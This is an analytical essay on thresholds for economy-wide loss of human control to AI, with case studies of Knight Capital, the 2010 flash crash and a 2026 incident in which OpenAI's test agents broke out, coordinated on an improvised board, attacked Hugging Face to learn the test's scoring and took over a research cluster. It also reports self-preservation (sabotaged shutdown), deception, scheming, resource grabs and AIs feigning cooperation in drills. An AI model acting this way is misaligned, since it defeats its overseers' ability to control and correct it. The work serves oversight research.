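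People who depend on AI more heavily find it harder to stop. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which ten frequent users in South Korea were asked to work without chatbots for four days and keep a diary. The participants postponed tasks, gave some up and accepted rougher writing than usual. Some turned to other people for help, and two found that help more useful than the chatbot's. Participants often underestimated how long work would take without AI, so a distributor that asks its staff how quickly they could go back to buying by hand should expect answers that are too optimistic.

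Ten volunteers, six of them students, can't represent a workforce. They could also choose when to take part, and one said she would have refused if she had had a programming assignment that week. Postponing work makes sense when it can wait and people will have the chatbot back on Friday, but a distributor can't postpone food deliveries until then.

Unplanned outages would give better evidence, because nobody can schedule them for a convenient time. Oh and colleagues mention one in November 2025, when a failure at the internet company Cloudflare disrupted ChatGPT and many other services. Researchers could compare how quickly different firms noticed such an outage and which activities they stopped. But they could learn little from an outage of a few hours about how long it would take to replace a system permanently.

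If AI systems did enough of an economy's work, people could not do that work themselves even if they had kept every skill. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano imagined delegating work to 100 billion AI workers, about twelve for every person alive. He argued that people would have no other way to get the work done and that the AI workers could prevent them from reversing the change. Taking control back would then require other AI systems that people could trust, or a decision to live with much less output.

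### Who would go first?

Distributors may be able to return buying to humans but be unwilling to do so alone. Suppose a distributor has sales of 100 and costs of 98, and replacing its AI agent with human buyers raises its costs by 3 per cent, to about 101. If its rivals keep their agents, it can't raise its prices without losing customers, so it loses about 1. If all forty distributors switch together and raise prices by 3 per cent, each has sales of 103 and still makes a profit of about 2, provided shoppers buy as much as before.

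Christiano expects countries to face the same problem, because those that slow down would fall behind economically and militarily. The participants in the Korean study also regarded working without AI as a competitive disadvantage, although they went without it for only four days.

A ministry could test how much of distributors' reluctance to bring back human buyers comes from fear of going first. It could ask all forty distributors to sign a commitment to bring them back that takes effect only when thirty have signed. If most sign, they were mainly afraid of acting alone, and the ministry could solve the problem by coordinating them. If hardly any sign, they probably don't want human buyers back on any terms, or know they couldn't manage the change. Competition law often restricts agreements between rivals, so the ministry might have to authorise the arrangement.

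### Rehearsing the loss of a supplier

Banks already have to prepare for losing important technology suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires them to make and test plans for leaving the suppliers that support their critical functions, and to test their continuity plans at least once a year. British regulators require banks to set an impact tolerance for each important service, such as payments. The tolerance is the most disruption the service could suffer before the harm became intolerable, including a time limit. Banks must then test whether they could stay within it in severe but plausible conditions.

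The impact tolerance closely resembles the right-hand side of the recovery-time condition, and a food ministry could adopt it. But regulators wrote these rules for technology failures at financial firms, and a bank can meet them by switching to another automated system without returning any decisions to people. Banks that test their plans separately may also be relying on the same replacement.

A test for the food supply should cover a whole region. The ministry would have every distributor there stop using its AI agents on a day that managers don't know in advance, with emergency stocks ready in case the drill went wrong. Observers would record when managers noticed, who decided what to do, and when orders placed by hand reached their normal volume. One success would prove little, because even if twenty such drills all succeeded, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent,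 and higher during a flood.

Drills cannot show whether AI systems would let people replace them for real. When RAND asked Boudreaux why a loss of human agency might be irreversible, his first reason was that AI systems in control would have to decide to give power back. He also mentioned lost skills and the cost of removing systems that are embedded everywhere. A system of the kind Christiano describes would cooperate in a drill, because resisting would reveal its aims while people could still act on the warning. People should therefore plan for a real recovery to take at least as long as the one in the drill.

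## Thresholds that have been proposed

A ministry that has timed its drills and sampled its decisions still needs thresholds, which are stated values or conditions beyond which a judgement or a response changes. Researchers and legislators have proposed thresholds for damage, for the behaviour of AI systems, for people's part in decisions, and for the point beyond which nobody can reverse a change. They wrote nearly all of these for single AI systems, national disasters or group decisions, so anyone judging an economy has to borrow them.

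Two invented cases help to compare the proposed thresholds. In the first, the bad week, a faulty update makes the purchasing agents of a large country's food distributors order the wrong goods and ignore cancellations. Food worth $2 billion spoils, but nobody is hurt. By the following Monday the developer has replaced the update, and the agents obey their managers again. The second case is South, the imaginary country whose owners could not stop their agents buying contaminated cattle feed, but set a few years earlier, when the feed was safe and nobody had tried to change what the agents bought. Output is growing by 4 per cent a year and the shops are full, but nobody could redirect production if they wanted to. A threshold for economy-wide loss of control should be met in South but not in the bad week.

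### Damage

Stix and colleagues sort failures into three degrees by how much harm they do and how hard it is to stop.

| Degree | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, easy to contain | OpenAI's agent Operator bought a product when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest one |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage that people can contain, though perhaps at great cost | An AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow down until people take it offline |
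| Strict loss of control | The greatest possible harm, with no way back | Human extinction |

They do not count a deviation as a loss of control. They reached this conclusion by reviewing 130 works on the future of AI, in which they found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four definitions of loss of control from laws and expert reports. Only 12 scenarios were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost. They took half of those estimates from published figures for similar events and worked out the rest themselves. Four of the 12 scenarios end in human extinction, and they class only one as economic disruption.

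They convert each cost to a scale from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴).

A loss of $1 scores 0 and a loss of $550 trillion scores 100. Because the scale is logarithmic, each tenfold increase in cost adds about 6.8 points. The line between Deviation and Bounded loss of control is at $1.4 billion, which scores

100 × 9.146 / 14.740 ≈ 62.

The wholesaler's fish order, worth 90,000 euros, would score about 34 even if the firm had lost all of it. The bad week scores 63, just above the threshold.

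The $1.4 billion threshold comes from disaster planning. In 2011 the US Department of Homeland Security led an assessment of which events would matter to the whole nation. It set the threshold at $100 million of direct losses for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, and at $1 billion for cyberattacks on data. Stix and colleagues adjusted the $1 billion figure for inflation.

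The scenarios give little support for a threshold of exactly $1.4 billion. The cheapest of the 12 would cost $30 billion, about 21 times as much, so a threshold of $5 billion or $20 billion would have fitted them equally well. Stix and colleagues say their boundaries are not exact. The threshold also suits a large country better than a small one. A loss of $1.4 billion is about 0.004 per cent of a year's income in the United States, but 7 per cent in a country with a yearly income of $20 billion.

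A bigger difficulty is that the scale does not measure how long a failure lasts. Stix and colleagues plot severity and persistence on separate axes, but few scenarios include any detail about persistence, so they use the same cost estimate for both. The bad week therefore scores 63 for persistence although it lasted only seven days. A fault that cost $200 million a year for ten years, with nobody able to stop it, would get the same score. Stix and colleagues defend the shortcut with evidence that longer blackouts, heatwaves and banking crises cost more. That is reasonable for disasters, which do harm for as long as they last, but South has been without control for years and has no damage to put into the formula.

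Stix and colleagues leave human disempowerment out of their report because of its "uncertain nature". Their method would have excluded most disempowerment scenarios anyway, because they counted a scenario as concrete only if they could estimate its cost. They also warn that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", in which society is heading for serious harm before any damage appears. Loss of control at that stage would not cross a threshold based on damage.

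### Damage thresholds in law

California and New York have both written damage figures into laws on advanced AI. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the Californian law, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. New York's governor signed an amended version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The New York State Senate's bill text uses the same two figures, also for a single incident. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

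A loss of $1 billion scores 61 on the scale that Stix and colleagues use, almost the same as their own threshold. This agreement shouldn't be taken as evidence that the figure is right, because legislators may have preferred a round number. California changed the casualty threshold while writing its law. An earlier draft, summarised in an Assembly analysis, had set it at more than 100 people.

A billion dollars is a very low threshold for judging an economy, since the United States earns that much in about 16 minutes. Its real value also falls as prices rise. Inflation since 2011 turned $1 billion into the $1.4 billion that Stix and colleagues use, and another rise of that size would cut the real value of California's threshold by nearly 30 per cent. From 2027, a state department must advise every year on whether to update the law's definitions of the models and developers it covers, but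 that duty does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

Under the single-incident rule, the result depends on how investigators count incidents. If one update caused the bad week, the $2 billion loss exceeds the threshold. If forty distributors had each lost $50 million through unrelated faults, the country would have lost just as much food, but no incident would have reached the threshold. A fault that cost $900 million every month would also never reach it, unless somebody treated the months as one incident.

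The model must also have done one of three things: given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The agents in the bad week ignored cancellations, so a lawyer could argue that they evaded their users' control. If nobody had tried to cancel the orders, the same food might have spoiled without the incident meeting the definition.

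Neither law counts a fall in share prices as damage. New York's bill excludes it in a separate section, and a California Assembly analysis lists the same exclusion for California. A stock market panic therefore can't turn a minor fault into a catastrophe in the legal sense. But the exclusion also leaves out one of the few quick signs that investors think a company's owners have lost control of it.

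These laws regulate the companies that develop the most advanced models and were never meant to judge economies. The companies must plan for catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. The laws also set a lower threshold for reporting, which covers any loss of control that causes even one death or injury, regardless of the financial damage. Developers have 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York, but only 24 hours in either state if lives are in imminent danger. After the bad week, a Californian developer could report eight days after the problem ended and still meet the 15-day deadline.

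Legislators could avoid flagging the bad week by raising the damage threshold. A threshold of $1 trillion, which scores 81, would exclude almost every failure that a country could repair in a week. It would still miss South, as would any threshold above zero.

### The behaviour of AI systems

A threshold based on behaviour could give warning before any damage occurs. The Institute for Security and Technology borrowed its approach from intelligence agencies, which list the signs that would precede an attack and then watch for them. It developed seven indicators through four closed expert meetings, interviews and two crisis exercises.

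| Indicator | What it means | What a purchasing agent might do |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursuing a different goal while appearing to cooperate | Favour one supplier and record the orders as routine |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable people or situations | Ask the least experienced buyer to raise its spending limit |
| Deception | Systematically giving people false beliefs | Report stock that the depot does not have |
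| Self-preserving behaviour | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | Disable the program that would switch it off |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access, permissions or help beyond its limits | Open a line of credit with a supplier |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only in training | Keep choosing the cheapest delivery during a flood, when the firm needs the fastest |
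| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually becoming less aligned while in use | Exceed its budget by a little more each month |

Goal misgeneralisation is the least obvious of these. The Institute describes an experiment in which researchers trained a program to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a computer game level. When they moved the coin to the middle, the program ran past it to the end. An agent trained only in years of plentiful food could similarly have learned a rule that fails in a shortage.

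The Institute combines the indicators into warning levels from 0 to 5. Level 3 includes cases where two or more indicators appear in the same system, and Level 4 includes cases where three or more appear together. At Level 5, control mechanisms no longer work and large-scale harm is occurring. The bad week would probably reach at least Level 3, because the same behaviour appears across many firms.

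According to the Institute, all seven indicators have already appeared in experiments, research or everyday use. In one experiment, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. That is evidence about the model, but it would be the same whether no distributor used o3 or all of them did. The presence of an indicator alone therefore can't be a threshold for an economy. An investigator would also need to know how many organisations use the system, what they use it for, and whether they could manage without it.

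The Institute limits its study to general-purpose AI systems, mainly language models and the agents built on them, but it draws a distinction that would help with economies too. It says Soviet citizens lost control *to* a political system by giving up property and freedoms, and lost control *of* that system as keeping the regime in power replaced its original aims. With AI, people lose control to a system by gradually handing over their say, and lose control of it when it escapes its limits. The seven indicators mostly describe a system that escapes its limits or pursues the wrong goal, and people can hand over their say to agents that show none of these indicators.

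South is in that position. Its agents have no reason to deceive anyone as long as nobody asks them to change. When parliament bans the feed and the agents buy it under other names, an investigator might well record deception and self-preserving behaviour. But by then people have already tried to exercise control and found that they had lost it. If the agents openly reported that their contracts could not be unwound, investigators might not get even that late warning.

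### Human participation

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions, the groups whose agreement can settle a decision. The threshold would apply in high-stakes areas such as democratic government, military uses of AI and critical infrastructure. They give no number, and say the minimum should depend on what each area needs for its decisions to be legitimate and reversible. They suggest that organisations such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could measure the make-up of these coalitions alongside an AI system's reliability and security.

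The lowest useful minimum would be one person in every decisive coalition. The people could then block any decision by all opposing it, but this veto may not be enough to take back control. For example, a distributor's committee of three people and two AI members might need four votes to change its own membership. Any four members would include at least two people, twice the minimum, but also at least one AI member. The people therefore couldn't remove the AI members if both voted to stay.

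A minimum that protects reversibility therefore has to specify what people can do without an AI system's agreement. They should at least be able to remove the system. If the same committee could change its membership by a simple majority, its three people could remove an AI system whenever they agreed.

Anyone setting a minimum also has to specify which decisions it covers. If it covers every order, any country whose agents buy food on their own is below it before, during and after the bad week, and people would learn to ignore the permanent alarm. If it covers only spending limits and large contracts, both cases may pass. South's owners still have the formal authority to set their agents' goals, so every coalition that can change the rules includes a person, but the new rules have no effect.

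Boudreaux describes another possible threshold in his interview with RAND. He says people would no longer be in charge once AI had shaped all the options they were given. A board would cross this threshold as soon as it let an AI system shortlist every supplier, even if the directors could read all the applications at any time. The threshold would be more useful if it also required that people had no practical way to find the options left out.

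### Irreversibility

Moon and Boudreaux suggest monitoring how close decision-making is to the irreversible end state in their model, where a single minimal coalition settles every choice. This end state has a precise definition, which few of the other thresholds have, and the bad week is far from meeting it. South would meet it if its agents could change their arrangements only by unanimous agreement, since all of them together would then be the only group able to change anything.

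But people may lose their last chance to act well before the end state is reached. On the committee that needs four votes, people can't remove the two AI members, yet five groups of four could still settle a matter. An auditor who waited until only one such group remained would see no emergency. The Institute for Security and Technology acknowledges a similar problem with its own levels, because the systems concerned may already be in large-scale use by Level 4.

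A threshold for action has to come earlier than the point of no return by at least as long as people need to respond. If a quantity shrinks by a constant fraction each year, then

action level = level of no return / (1 − yearly loss)^(years needed to respond).

Take the distributors that lose a fifth of their remaining experienced buyers each year and need a third of the original number to start buying by hand again. If the government needs two years to pass a law and carry it out, the action level is

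(1/3) / 0.8² ≈ 0.52.

The government has to begin when 52 per cent of the buyers are left, a little under three years after the decline started. If it needs four years, it has to begin when 81 per cent are left, less than a year into the decline. At that point most people would see a modest reduction in staff and no reason for a law.

This calculation requires the level of no return, which nobody knows for an economy. A ministry could estimate it for one function at a time by running drills with fewer and fewer buyers until one fails. The estimate would be rough, so a prudent ministry would set its action level above it.

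### False alarms and late alarms

Futurium's *Seven Feedback Loops* is unusual in naming thresholds for an entire economy. It is an unsigned paper on a European Commission website and is not presented as the Commission's position. One threshold is the point at which AI reduces consumers' total income "below economic sustainability levels". Another is the point at which too few people have the expertise to govern complex AI systems. The paper gives no figure for either, but rates the lack of expertise as red, its higher warning level. Part of its evidence is that 77 per cent of new AI jobs require a master's degree, but employers' requirements are weak evidence of whether anyone can govern the systems. Without a figure for each threshold, nobody can tell whether an economy has crossed it, show that the red rating is wrong, or say what would lower the rating to yellow.

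A higher threshold gives more time to act but causes more false alarms. If the ministry in the buyers' example acts at 81 per cent, it has four years left, but it will also react whenever distributors merge and need fewer staff. If it waits until 40 per cent, few harmless changes will set off the alarm, but it will have less than a year left. Stix and colleagues fear that vague definitions encourage people to "cry wolf" over minor failures, which would make the public sceptical of serious ones. They also accept that some of the minor failures they exclude may be early signs of something worse.

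False alarms are a bigger problem when the event is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that an economy begins to slip out of control in one year out of 100. A ministry has a test that detects this 90 per cent of the time and gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of other years. Over a century it can expect 0.9 real alarms and about 5 false ones, so only about 15 per cent of its alarms are real. The ministry can raise that share by requiring two or three such tests to give the alarm together.

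| Tests that must agree | Chance of detecting a real loss | False alarms per century | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90 per cent | About 5 | 15 per cent |
| Two | 81 per cent | About 0.25 | 77 per cent |
| Three | 73 per cent | About 0.01 | 98 per cent |

The second column shows that with three tests, the ministry misses more than a quarter of real losses, up from a tenth. It may also catch the others later, because it has to wait for the slowest test.

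The table assumes that the tests' errors are independent. But a bad harvest could empty the depots, slow deliveries and use up every distributor's spare capacity at once. If an outside shock like this sets off all three tests in one year out of 50, the ministry will have about two false alarms a century, and only about 27 per cent of its alarms will be real. Adding a fourth test won't help if the same harvest would set it off, so the ministry would gain much more from tests of different things. The Institute's higher warning levels have the same weakness, because one fault in one model could easily cause several of its indicators to appear together.

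How sure a ministry needs to be that an alarm is real depends on what it intends to do. An action that costs C and would prevent a loss of H is worth taking when the chance that the alarm is real exceeds C/H. Suppose losing control of the food supply would cost 100 billion euros. An emergency drill that costs 10 million is worthwhile if the chance is above one in 10,000. Making every distributor rehire its buyers, at a cost of 20 billion, requires a chance above 20 per cent. One alarm from the table, with a 15 per cent chance of being real, would justify the drill but not the rehiring. If two tests agreed, they would justify both actions.

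So the ministry doesn't have to choose a single threshold. It can investigate when any one test raises an alarm and reserve expensive measures for when several do. This reduces the harm from false alarms without delaying the ministry's first response. It works only if the early steps are cheap and people take them every time, even after repeated investigations have found nothing.

### Which conditions belong together

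Economy-wide loss is defined as people being unable to redirect production and unable to regain that ability, so a threshold for declaring it should require evidence of both. Production would have to stop responding to households, owners and governments alike, and recovery would have to take longer than people could manage without the AI systems. Investigators would also have to find both conditions in most of the functions people depend on, since a country can lose control of its food supply but keep control of its electricity.

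| Threshold | The bad week | South |
|---|---|---|
| Damage above $1.4 billion | Flags it | Misses it |
| Several behavioural indicators | Probably flags it | Misses it until somebody tries to redirect the agents |
| Minimum human participation | Depends on which decisions it covers | Misses it if owners keep their formal authority |
| A single coalition that settles everything | Ignores it | May flag it, but too late to act |
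| No redirection and no timely recovery | Ignores it | Flags it, if somebody runs the tests |

In the bad week, the distributors could not redirect their agents for several days, so the case briefly meets the condition on redirection. It fails the condition on recovery because the developer restored control within the week. Without the recovery condition, any serious computer failure could set off an alarm.

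The combined conditions do not include damage. A very costly failure is a good reason to investigate, but requiring damage would exclude South, the case that most needs detecting. However, the combined threshold is harder to apply than one based on damage, because insurers and accountants calculate damage whether or not anyone is thinking about AI, while evidence that people can't redirect an economy comes only from trying. In South, somebody would have to order a change that nobody yet needed, such as a different cattle feed for one month in one province, and check what the dairies bought.

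## The criteria applied to actual failures

Nobody has tried such an experiment on a whole economy. The nearest evidence comes from automated systems that stopped doing what their owners wanted, and from the investigations that followed. This section covers three cases: a trading firm's runaway orders in 2012, the US stock market crash of 6 May 2010, and an attack by OpenAI's agents on another AI company in July 2026. The first two involved only programs that followed rules people had written, not AI agents, but they still show how trouble spreads, and who can stop it, when machines act faster than people. The same four questions apply to each case: whether the failures were connected, whether people still made the decisions, whether people could take back control, and whether the economy still responded to people.

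### Knight Capital's runaway orders

On the morning of 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders into the stock market in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The US stock market regulator, the SEC (2013), found that the firm had made two mistakes with its router, the program that sends orders to exchanges. In 2005 it moved a piece of code, which broke a function it had stopped using but not removed. In late July 2012 it installed new code incorrectly, and some customers' orders then triggered the broken function. The router no longer registered when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more.

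Knight sent nearly 19,000 orders for each one it was trying to fill. It traded 397 million shares, built up several billion dollars of positions it did not want, and lost more than $460 million, about $10 million a minute. The loss pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Although Knight could not direct its router at all for those 45 minutes, the failure scores 59 on the damage scale proposed by Stix and colleagues, three points below their threshold for loss of control.

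Knight had a chance to prevent this before the market opened, when one of its internal systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and identified an error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Knight had also failed to connect its risk controls to the router. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a summary of the legal case, explains that orders did not stop automatically when the firm passed its own limits and kept going out while technology staff looked for the fault. If the loss built up evenly, an automatic stop at $50 million would have ended it after about five minutes.

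Knight's deadline therefore depended on how long it could afford to leave its system running, whereas the deadline in the recovery-time condition depends on how long people can do without a system. A food distributor whose agent orders the wrong goods faces both deadlines, because switching the agent off may empty the shops and leaving it on fills the depots with goods it doesn't need.

The market kept operating, and the law was still enforced. The SEC already had a rule requiring trading firms to keep safeguards against such errors, and it enforced the rule for the first time against Knight. Fourteen months after the failure, the firm agreed to pay $12 million, less than 3 per cent of what it had lost, and to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

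### The crash of 6 May 2010

Knight's fault was confined to one firm, but the crash two years earlier, on 6 May 2010, spread through a whole market. US share prices began to fall sharply at about 2.32 in the afternoon. The Dow Jones index fell to about 9 per cent down at its lowest point, then regained much of that within roughly half an hour. More than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, took place at prices more than 60 per cent away from those of moments before, according to CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staff of the two US market regulators. The main indices closed about 3 per cent down.

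The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee (2011), a panel of economists, former regulators and finance executives, described how the trouble spread. One institution's automated order moved the price of E-mini futures, which are contracts on the S&P 500 share index. Prices of many shares and funds moved in response. Some automated traders sold, while others withdrew because they were unsure what was happening. Late price data made more withdraw. With fewer orders left in the market, each new sale could move prices further.

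This looks like a cascade, although it may have happened without any program malfunctioning. *The Flash Crash*, a study of records from the futures market, found that high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, traded much as they had on the previous three days, and concluded that they did not cause the crash. In its account, investors who wanted to sell briefly outnumbered those who wanted to buy, and short-term traders would buy the excess only at a much lower price. The Committee noted that observers still disagreed about how much each cause contributed.

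A rule written in advance helped to stop the fall. Duffy (2010) told a US Senate committee that the futures price dropped 12.75 points in about half a second, and the exchange's system then automatically paused trading for five seconds. Buyers entered orders and the price rebounded at once. The Committee credited the exchange for this, but doubted that five seconds would be enough if real bad news had caused the fall. A series of such pauses might give only other programs time to respond. Many of the automated strategies that had shut down restarted only after senior staff had reviewed them and reset them by hand.

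People made the remaining decisions more slowly. As the markets closed that day, officials from the exchanges agreed to cancel any trade made between 2.40 and 3.00 at a price at least 60 per cent above or below the last price before 2.40. The SEC reported that this covered 286 securities. If a share had last traded at $40, the officials cancelled a sale at $16, but an investor who had sold at $17 had to bear the loss. In June the exchanges began to pause trading for at least five minutes in any S&P 500 share whose price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes.

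The cost of the crash depends on when one measures it. Around $1 trillion of share value disappeared for a few minutes, which would score 81 on the scale used by Stix and colleagues, far above Knight's loss. But most of that value returned before the market closed. The crash is therefore a good reason for the clauses in the Californian and New York laws that leave share prices out of the definition of damage.

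### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. It had removed some safeguards to see their full ability, and it intended each agent to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents instead exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored. According to OpenAI, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing servers and copied four private collections of code.

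The agents' failures had a common cause. Some of the test's tasks were unintentionally impossible, and the agents rarely gave up. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to appear there as a solved one. Most of the agents involved also ran on the same unreleased model.

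The failure also spread from agent to agent. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found that 9 had received work, directly or through others, from a single coordinating agent. Still, most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never used the board. Removing the impossible tasks would have dealt with the common cause, and keeping the agents apart would have dealt with the spread.

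Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its monitoring system, which uses AI to sort security signals, flagged the intrusion, and the company disclosed it on 16 July in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to unusual activity by agents in its research systems. While investigating, they found stolen Hugging Face credentials, and on 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack.

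OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led staff to a similar board, and those on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. In early July the agents' activity caused an internal service to fail. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the routes it knew of and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day agents had built a new board. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

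OpenAI took about three weeks after the alert of 27 June to recognise what was happening. It then immediately began stopping the tests. It also cut the research systems' internet access, and by 29 July it had shut down every version of the main model it could find. None of this ended the attack on Hugging Face, which had already wound down on 12 July as many of the agents' runs ended. METR could not establish why so many ended at the same moment. Hugging Face repaired its systems by closing the flaws, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing the credentials. Meanwhile, agents had moved on to OpenAI's own network, where they gained full control of a research cluster on 19 July.

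Nobody has published the total cost of the events. OpenAI says they did not affect its customers' data or the availability of its products. METR estimates that its investigation alone used about $400,000 of computing credits. METR had more than a thousand very long transcripts to examine and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

Hugging Face also relied on AI for its recovery. It first tried to analyse the attacker's records with commercial AI models, but their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. The company then switched to a model it could run on its own computers and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. A food distributor that planned to replace a failed agent with another company's model could meet a similar refusal, and would be better off discovering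 this in a drill.

### Did the 2026 incidents share a cause?

Anthropic and Meta also disclosed attacks by their agents in 2026. ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) reports that testers had deliberately removed safeguards in all of these incidents. But Anthropic's and Meta's models had internet access, by design or by mistake, while OpenAI's agents had to break out to get it. Dubach's personal blog post, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, adds that OpenAI described other incidents, involving the UK's AI Security Institute and the testing company Irregular, as separate.

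The companies shared a way of testing but did not all use the same model, so no single update could have made all their agents fail on the same day. A shared practice can still cause similar failures month after month, and these would look unrelated to anyone who recorded only the model and its supplier. To show that the practice was to blame, an investigator would also need to know how many tests without safeguards caused no trouble.

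After the attack, OpenAI measured how readily a model compromised its surroundings during the same kind of test. The tendency was weaker when the model ran with the instructions and software that accompany it in ChatGPT, and the largest reduction was more than 100-fold. This is the company's own measurement, but it suggests that the incidents exaggerate the danger from agents whose safeguards are on. Distributors might, however, switch off safeguards that delayed deliveries. If forty of them did so on the advice of the same consultant, any resulting failures would share a cause that a list of their AI suppliers would not reveal.

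### The answers compared

| | Knight Capital, 2012 | US stock market, 2010 | Hugging Face, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were the failures connected? | One fault in one firm | Yes, they spread between markets | Yes, through a common cause and by spreading |
| Did people still decide? | Not during the 45 minutes | Before and after the fall, hardly during it | On whether the tests ran, but not on the attack |
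| Could people take control back? | Yes, but after near-ruinous losses | Yes, within the day | Yes, after a first attempt had failed |
| Did the economy still respond to people? | Yes | Yes, after a brief break in share prices | Not tested |

A program paused the market in 2010, but people had decided beforehand what would trigger the pause, and within weeks they had added new pauses for individual shares. A distributor's managers make the same kind of decision when they set a spending limit for an agent. How well such decisions work depends on how well the people making them foresee what could go wrong, which is why the Committee worried about a fall with a different cause.

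The entry on OpenAI's staff is also open to dispute, since they hardly made a real choice on 27 June if they did not understand what the agents were doing. They did have the information that an improvised message board existed, and they had the authority to stop the test. In Chin and colleagues' terms, they could intervene but had too poor a model of the system to see that they should. Better monitoring might have been enough to fix this, but it would not have helped if they had understood the danger and been unable to switch anything off.

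The same case gets a "Yes" for recovery even though the first repair lasted only days. On 19 July, agents running on a different model regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind. But OpenAI owned the computers, so it could keep cutting off access until nothing was running. It could also accept losing the agents, because no one outside the company was relying on them.

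Nobody tried to use these agents to change what any industry produced, and the agents didn't run any industry. The last entry might still be "yes", since shops, banks and factories carried on throughout July, but an economy can keep running without responding to attempts to change it.

### Wide failures and permanent ones

A failure can spread widely and still be brief. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) draws on a 2018 classification of global catastrophes that separates three questions: which critical systems a disaster affects, how it spreads, and why people fail to prevent or limit it. The 2010 crash was severe in its spread, moving through futures, shares and funds within minutes. It was mild in the failure to limit it, because a trading pause was in place and people could cancel trades afterwards. Knight's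 failure barely spread but nearly destroyed the firm.

A temporary loss of control can also cause permanent damage. Knight did not recover its $460 million by repairing its router, and the investor who sold at $17 was still poorer afterwards. But both could still make decisions and have them carried out. In South, the country whose agents no longer follow their owners, nobody has lost any money, but no decision has any effect.

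None of the three cases was a permanent loss of control, but they are weak evidence of how often control returns. Even if they were a random sample of failures, three recoveries out of three would be compatible with a true rate of permanent loss as high as 63 per cent. They are far from a random sample, because investigators usually write their reports after somebody has regained control. A collection of official reports would therefore contain few permanent losses even if such losses were common.

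### A prosperous economy that does not respond

There is no historical example of the case that would be hardest to recognise. Suppose South goes on as it is for a decade, with steady growth, no outage, and no human decision that changes what it produces. People found out about the other failures because a firm lost money, prices collapsed, or a monitoring system raised an alert, but in South nothing like that would happen, so nobody would have a reason to look.

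The silence is also ambiguous. South's people may have stopped trying to change anything because they are content, but a government that never gives an order cannot discover that its orders have no effect. A country where people control production and like the results would also have full shops.

A first clue would be which parts of the economy are growing. Suppose that 60 per cent of South's output is at first goods and services for households, and the rest is equipment and materials for automated firms. If household output grows by only 0.5 per cent a year while total output grows by 4 per cent, the household share will fall to 43 per cent after ten years. Households would still have slightly more than before, so there might be no complaints. These figures would resemble the early stage of Critch's production web, but they would not prove that people had lost control, because a country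 may choose to invest heavily now and consume later. An investigator would have to find out who chose this and whether anyone had tried to reverse it.

Past decisions would provide stronger evidence. The investigator could list every tax, court order, strike and change of company ownership in the past ten years that was meant to change production, and write down the expected effect of each before looking at the results. Decisions that were later reversed would be especially informative. If one parliament taxed diesel lorries and the next abolished the tax, production of those lorries should have fallen and then recovered. A change in fashion or fuel prices might explain the fall or the recovery, but probably not both.

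AI agents that expect a ban on a cattle feed may stop buying it months before the law takes effect, so an investigator who measured from that date would see no response. Measurement should therefore start when people first discussed the ban in public.

Another way to check the result would be to have two teams of forecasters predict next year's output of, say, fifty products from current production, prices and the weather. Only one team would also know about new laws, strikes, investors' decisions and what households said they planned to buy. In an economy that responds to people, that team's predictions should usually be more accurate. The comparison would be informative only if people had made large changes during the years it covered. If the better-informed team still had no advantage over several such years, people's decisions would probably have stopped affecting production.

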